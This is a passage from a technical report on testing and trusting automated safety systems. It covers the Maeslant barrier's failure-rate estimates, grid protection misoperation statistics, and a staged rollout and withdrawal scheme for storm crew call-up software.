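The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam and about two million people around it, shows how an operator copes with too few demands. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, rest in docks on either side of the shipping channel. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the barrier closes fully automatically while a team watches and can step in, so the team is on the loop in the terms used here.

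Waasdorp (2025) describes the steps in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

1. A decision system called BOS reads weather forecasts, water levels and the state of the equipment.
2. It starts a closure if it expects the water to reach 3.0 metres above the Dutch reference level, roughly mean sea level, at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht.
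3. It picks the moment. If the Rhine is carrying less than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the gates can close once the sea passes 2 metres. If the river is higher, they close at slack water, between tides, to leave room behind them for the river water.
4. A second control system moves the gates out of their docks and lets water into them until they sink onto the riverbed.

The law allows at most one failure in 100 closure requests, according to Waasdorp. The barrier closes too rarely for its record to show whether it meets that limit. Water News Europe's *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm* called the closure for Storm Pia on 21 December 2023 its first storm closure since its completion in 1997, though Rijkswaterstaat dates its first closure of any kind to 2007. The agency also tests the barrier every year, but even 29 perfect annual tests, about as many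 as could have been held since 1997, would only rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10 or higher.

Rijkswaterstaat therefore has to calculate the failure rate from the barrier's parts, and the result has depended heavily on who did the calculation. Mooyaart (2025) recounts the history in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, a doctoral thesis that Rijkswaterstaat funded. The original target was 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and the builders made the closure fully automatic to avoid human error. In 2003 a new analysis estimated the failure rate at about 1 in 10.

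Two assumptions explain much of that hundredfold gap. The builders had estimated a single failure probability for all the software, while the new analysts estimated one for each software task, and the smallest of these was larger than the builders' total. The builders had also assumed a high standard of safety management, which Rijkswaterstaat had not put in place.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that the barrier could not achieve a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It relaxed the limit to 1 in 100 after a study found that this would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. The builders had automated the barrier to avoid human error, but to meet even the new limit, Rijkswaterstaat had to write formal procedures for staff to repair faults during a closure.

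Mooyaart reports that managers still find the limit hard to meet, and calculates that the barrier's failure to close accounts for more than 70 per cent of Rotterdam's flood frequency. If the sea level rises by about 25 centimetres, a limit ten times stricter could become the best value for money.

### How a fault tree works

Engineers use a fault tree to estimate how often a system will fail, working back from the failure to the faults that could cause it. For example, suppose a small tidal gate has control software and two motors, either of which can close the gate alone. The software fails on 0.4 per cent of demands and each motor on 5 per cent.

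The motors defeat the gate only if both fail. If they fail independently, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. The gate stays open if the software fails or both motors do:

1 − (1 − 0.004) × (1 − 0.0025) = 0.0065

The result is 0.65 per cent, comfortably within a limit of 1 in 100.

Now suppose that one motor failure in ten comes from something that stops both motors, such as water in the motor room. These shared failures happen on 0.5 per cent of demands. Both motors also fail for separate reasons on about 0.2 per cent of demands (0.045 × 0.045). With software failures included, the gate now fails on about 1.1 per cent of demands, which exceeds the limit even though each part is as reliable as before.

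Shared causes of failure are easy to mishandle. In a teaching example in Waasdorp's appendix, adding a shared power fault lowers the calculated failure rate from 3.01 to 2.75 per cent, although the text describes an increase. The calculation removes the shared failures from the separate parts and adds only some of them back. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by asking whether the change should raise or lower the failure rate.

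A fault tree helps because parts face far more demands than the whole system. If a barrier has 50 identical valves and staff test each one monthly, they collect 300 demands in six months. If no valve fails, those tests support a failure rate below 1 in 100 for a single valve. They provide much less evidence about a fault that would stop all 50 in a storm. Mooyaart recommends starting with test data from the Maeslant barrier's ballast system, which lets water in and out of the gates and contains many identical components.

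The barrier's real tree fills more than 1,200 pages and has a database file of over 7,000 lines. Mooyaart found many inconsistencies between the tree and its accompanying report, and judged the model difficult, if not impossible, to adapt.

### What the Delft thesis found

Waasdorp looked for events that the official analysis leaves out. He listed 58 candidates and focused on unknown or neglected events, ageing parts, and unverified human backup. He concluded that including such events could raise the estimated failure probability about tenfold or cut it by up to half.

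Software dominated the failure paths. The programs that control the dock doors on both banks ranked first, but their failure figures rest on a 2003 estimation method that later researchers criticised. Moving these programs up one reliability class lowered the fault tree's total by a fifth. The next weak point was one motherboard, which appeared repeatedly about 20 layers down. The tree also gave some parts a failure probability of exactly zero, although any real part can fail.

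The thesis gives the tree's total as 0.7 in one place and 0.07 in another. The smaller figure must be right, because Waasdorp adds an event with a probability of 0.05 and gets 0.12. A total of 0.07 means 7 failures in 100 demands, seven times the legal limit. The barrier could still meet the limit, because the total includes failures that staff could repair in time, which Rijkswaterstaat subtracts afterwards. But to get from 7 failures in 100 demands down to 1, staff would have to repair about six of every seven failures in time.

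There is little evidence that they could do so. The repair success rates come from a 1983 handbook on American nuclear plants, and Waasdorp found no systematic check of whether they apply to the barrier's own staff. He estimated that the overall failure probability would be 0.004 with highly trained operators, 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.09 with poor training. These figures are scenarios built from the same handbook, not measurements, but they show how much the failure probability depends on an untested assumption about the staff. An expert also told him about a water pump that nobody had tested after maintenance, so staff discovered its fault only when they needed it.

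Waasdorp's highest totals, between 0.31 and 0.39, are unusable as estimates because they count the baseline risk once for every event. He asked four experts how much each neglected event would add to a baseline risk of 0.01, then combined their answers as if each event also carried the full baseline. His results are consistent with a list of 36 events, for which the method gives about 0.30 even if none of them adds any risk. Treating the experts' average answer as a single event gives a total between 0.010 and 0.011. Waasdorp says the totals are not "decision-grade".

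An engineering consultancy argued that missing events need no separate entry because cautious estimates elsewhere in the tree already cover them. Waasdorp replies that nobody can tell whether those estimates are cautious enough, since much of the caution rests on expert judgement with little data. He is right, and his thesis gives good reasons to distrust a precise claim of 1 in 100, but his own figures can't show whether the caution is sufficient or establish a better number.

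### Grid protection, where engineers can count

Automatic protection on the electricity grid acts thousands of times a year. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, relays detect the abnormal current and open the circuit breakers to disconnect the line.

A remedial action scheme, the grid automation described earlier under NERC's rules, protects the wider system instead of one piece of equipment. Suppose a power station sends 1,500 megawatts to a city over two lines that can each carry 1,000. If lightning knocks out one line, the other will overload. When the scheme detects that one line is out and the station is sending more than 1,000 megawatts, it shuts down a 500-megawatt generator before the second line fails too. If the station is sending only 800 megawatts, the scheme does nothing.

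Such a scheme may go years without being needed, so it has the same problem as the barrier, but ordinary protection does not. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) counts a misoperation when protection fails to act, acts too late or acts when it shouldn't, and divides the number of misoperations by the number of all operations. The rates below cover protection systems in general and shouldn't be read as failure rates for remedial action schemes. They come from WECC in the west and MRO in the Midwest, which, like ReliabilityFirst, each monitor grid reliability in one region. MRO's figure appears in Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

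| Region and period | Misoperations | Operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, October to December 2025 | 53 | 1,223 | 4.3% |
| West, July to September 2025 | 41 | 1,208 | 3.4% |
| West, 2024 | – | – | 4.55% |
| Midwest, 2024 | – | – | Nearly 6% |

Three months of western data are enough to place the underlying rate between about 3 and 6 per cent. The rise from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent could easily be chance. Nobody will be able to make as precise an estimate for the Maeslant barrier this century.

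These rates include unnecessary actions as well as failures to act, so they aren't rates of failure on demand. *NERC MISOPS*, an older American study, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation. If nine in ten of the 53 western misoperations were unnecessary trips, only about five were failures to act, or roughly 0.4 per cent of operations. An operator should publish the two counts separately.

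Many of the causes were human. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41 per cent of western misoperations in 2024 to incorrect settings and 14 per cent to relay failures. MRO also names human performance as a recurring theme in its two papers on misoperations.

A relay with the wrong setting still operates exactly as it was set. The equivalent at the storm company would be a trigger entered as 90 miles an hour instead of 90 kilometres an hour. Testing can catch such mistakes, but only if the project allows time for it. MRO warns that tight construction schedules contribute to misoperations when engineers can't check a protection scheme thoroughly before it goes live.

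### A test in four stages

In *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, Liu, Chu and Feng (2026) reviewed 198 studies and found that checks on decision algorithms were limited. Their grading scheme gives a study credit for comparing its results with a baseline, and withholds the top grade if the study reports no safety figures, such as delays, false alarms or missed detections. A buyer could ask a vendor for the same comparison and figures.

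The storm company could gather its own evidence in four stages. The suggested numbers below are based on the table of clean demands above and apply to crew standby, where mistakes waste wages and slow repairs.

| Stage | What the software does | When it moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Handles 299 different past and invented cases | It follows the written limits in all of them |
| Silent running | Makes live decisions beside the duty manager but sends nothing | 59 decisions in a row without a fault, and errors no more costly than the manager's |
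| Limited live use | Calls up at most 5 crews, with the manager at her desk | 29 call-ups and drills in a row without a failure |
| Full use | Calls up as many as 20 crews at any hour | – |

The replay is easy enough to run to the strictest standard. It should include old storms, broken feeds, conflicting forecasts and requests just over a cap. If the software breaks a limit, the engineers should fix it and run 299 fresh cases, because a program can easily pass a test that its engineers have just studied. A clean result supports a failure rate below 1 in 100 only for cases like those in the set. The replay also doesn't test whether a message reaches a crew at night.

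Silent running tests the live data feeds. If the coast gets about thirty forecasts of winds of 70 kilometres an hour or more each winter, collecting 59 decisions will take two winters. The software must make a decision for every such forecast, including those where the right decision is to do nothing.

Limited live use also tests the phones, hotels and crews. There may be too few real call-ups to estimate a failure rate, so unannounced drills can count if a crew has to receive and confirm the message. Drills test whether a call-up gets through, but not whether the decision to send it was right.

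### Comparing the software with the duty manager

During silent running, the manager should record her own decision before she sees the software's, as suggested earlier for pre-staging. She and the software should have the same forecasts and deadline. If she is asleep and doesn't answer, the company should score that as a decision not to act, because the result would have been the same.

Suppose the results after 60 forecasts are as follows.

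| | Manager right | Manager wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 44 | 9 |
| Software wrong | 3 | 4 |

The software was right in 53 of the 60 cases and the manager in 47. In 48 cases both were right or both were wrong, which doesn't show which is better, so the comparison rests on the 12 where only one was right. The software was right in 9 of those. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and 12 tosses give 9 or more heads about 7 per cent of the time. The result favours the software but falls short of 95 per cent confidence, which would have required it to be right in 10 of the 12.

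The kind of error also matters. Suppose the software's 7 errors were 2 misses and 5 false alarms, and the manager's 13 were 4 misses and 9 false alarms. If the company counts each miss as four false alarms, the software scores 13 and the manager 25. Lower is better, so the software meets the promotion rule.

That rule is lenient, since software slightly worse than the manager could pass it by luck. This is acceptable when a mistake only leaves some hotel rooms empty. For an action that could injure someone, the company should require that the software was right clearly more often than the manager when they disagreed, and that it never made a dangerous mistake the manager avoided.

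If the software is better than the manager, running it silently for two winters lets the manager's extra misses continue during that time. The company could shorten the test by adding cases from a neighbouring utility with similar weather. Skipping the test would save more time, but the company would then discover its faulty data feeds during a storm.

### When to withdraw permission

The company should write the withdrawal rules before the software goes live, when nobody has a failure to excuse. If the software breaks a "must never do" rule, the company should suspend it at once, whatever its record. For ordinary failures, such as a call-up that never reached the crews, the rules should set the number that triggers withdrawal.

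A workable rule is to return to limited use after two failures in 20 demands. The table shows how often a block of 20 demands would trigger this rule.

| True failure rate | Chance of two or more failures in 20 demands |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 1 in 5 | 93% |

The rule seldom suspends reliable software and usually suspends unreliable software, though it can miss a system that fails 1 time in 10. Withdrawing after a single failure would be stricter, but it would suspend software that fails only 1 time in 100 in about 18 per cent of such blocks. That is probably too strict for crew standby. Stopping to investigate every failure is reasonable for public warnings, where a single failure could kill people.

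The company should set a separate limit for false alarms, based on the rate the replay predicted. If that rate was 40 per cent, the company should expect about 8 needless call-ups in every 20. Thirteen or more would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so at 13 the owner should suspend automatic call-ups and check the forecast and the trigger.

These counts won't work for a system that acts once a decade. Its operator can test the parts often, as with the valves, and run the decision software on every minor storm or high tide without acting on its decisions. Rijkswaterstaat's standby team adds protection, but the operator should test it as strictly as the machine. The operator could introduce a fault during a practice closure without warning the team, and time the repair. Twenty-nine successful repairs in a row would support a claim that the team fails to make the repair less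 than 1 time in 10.

A software update or a new weather model should send the system back to the replay, followed by a shorter period of silent running.
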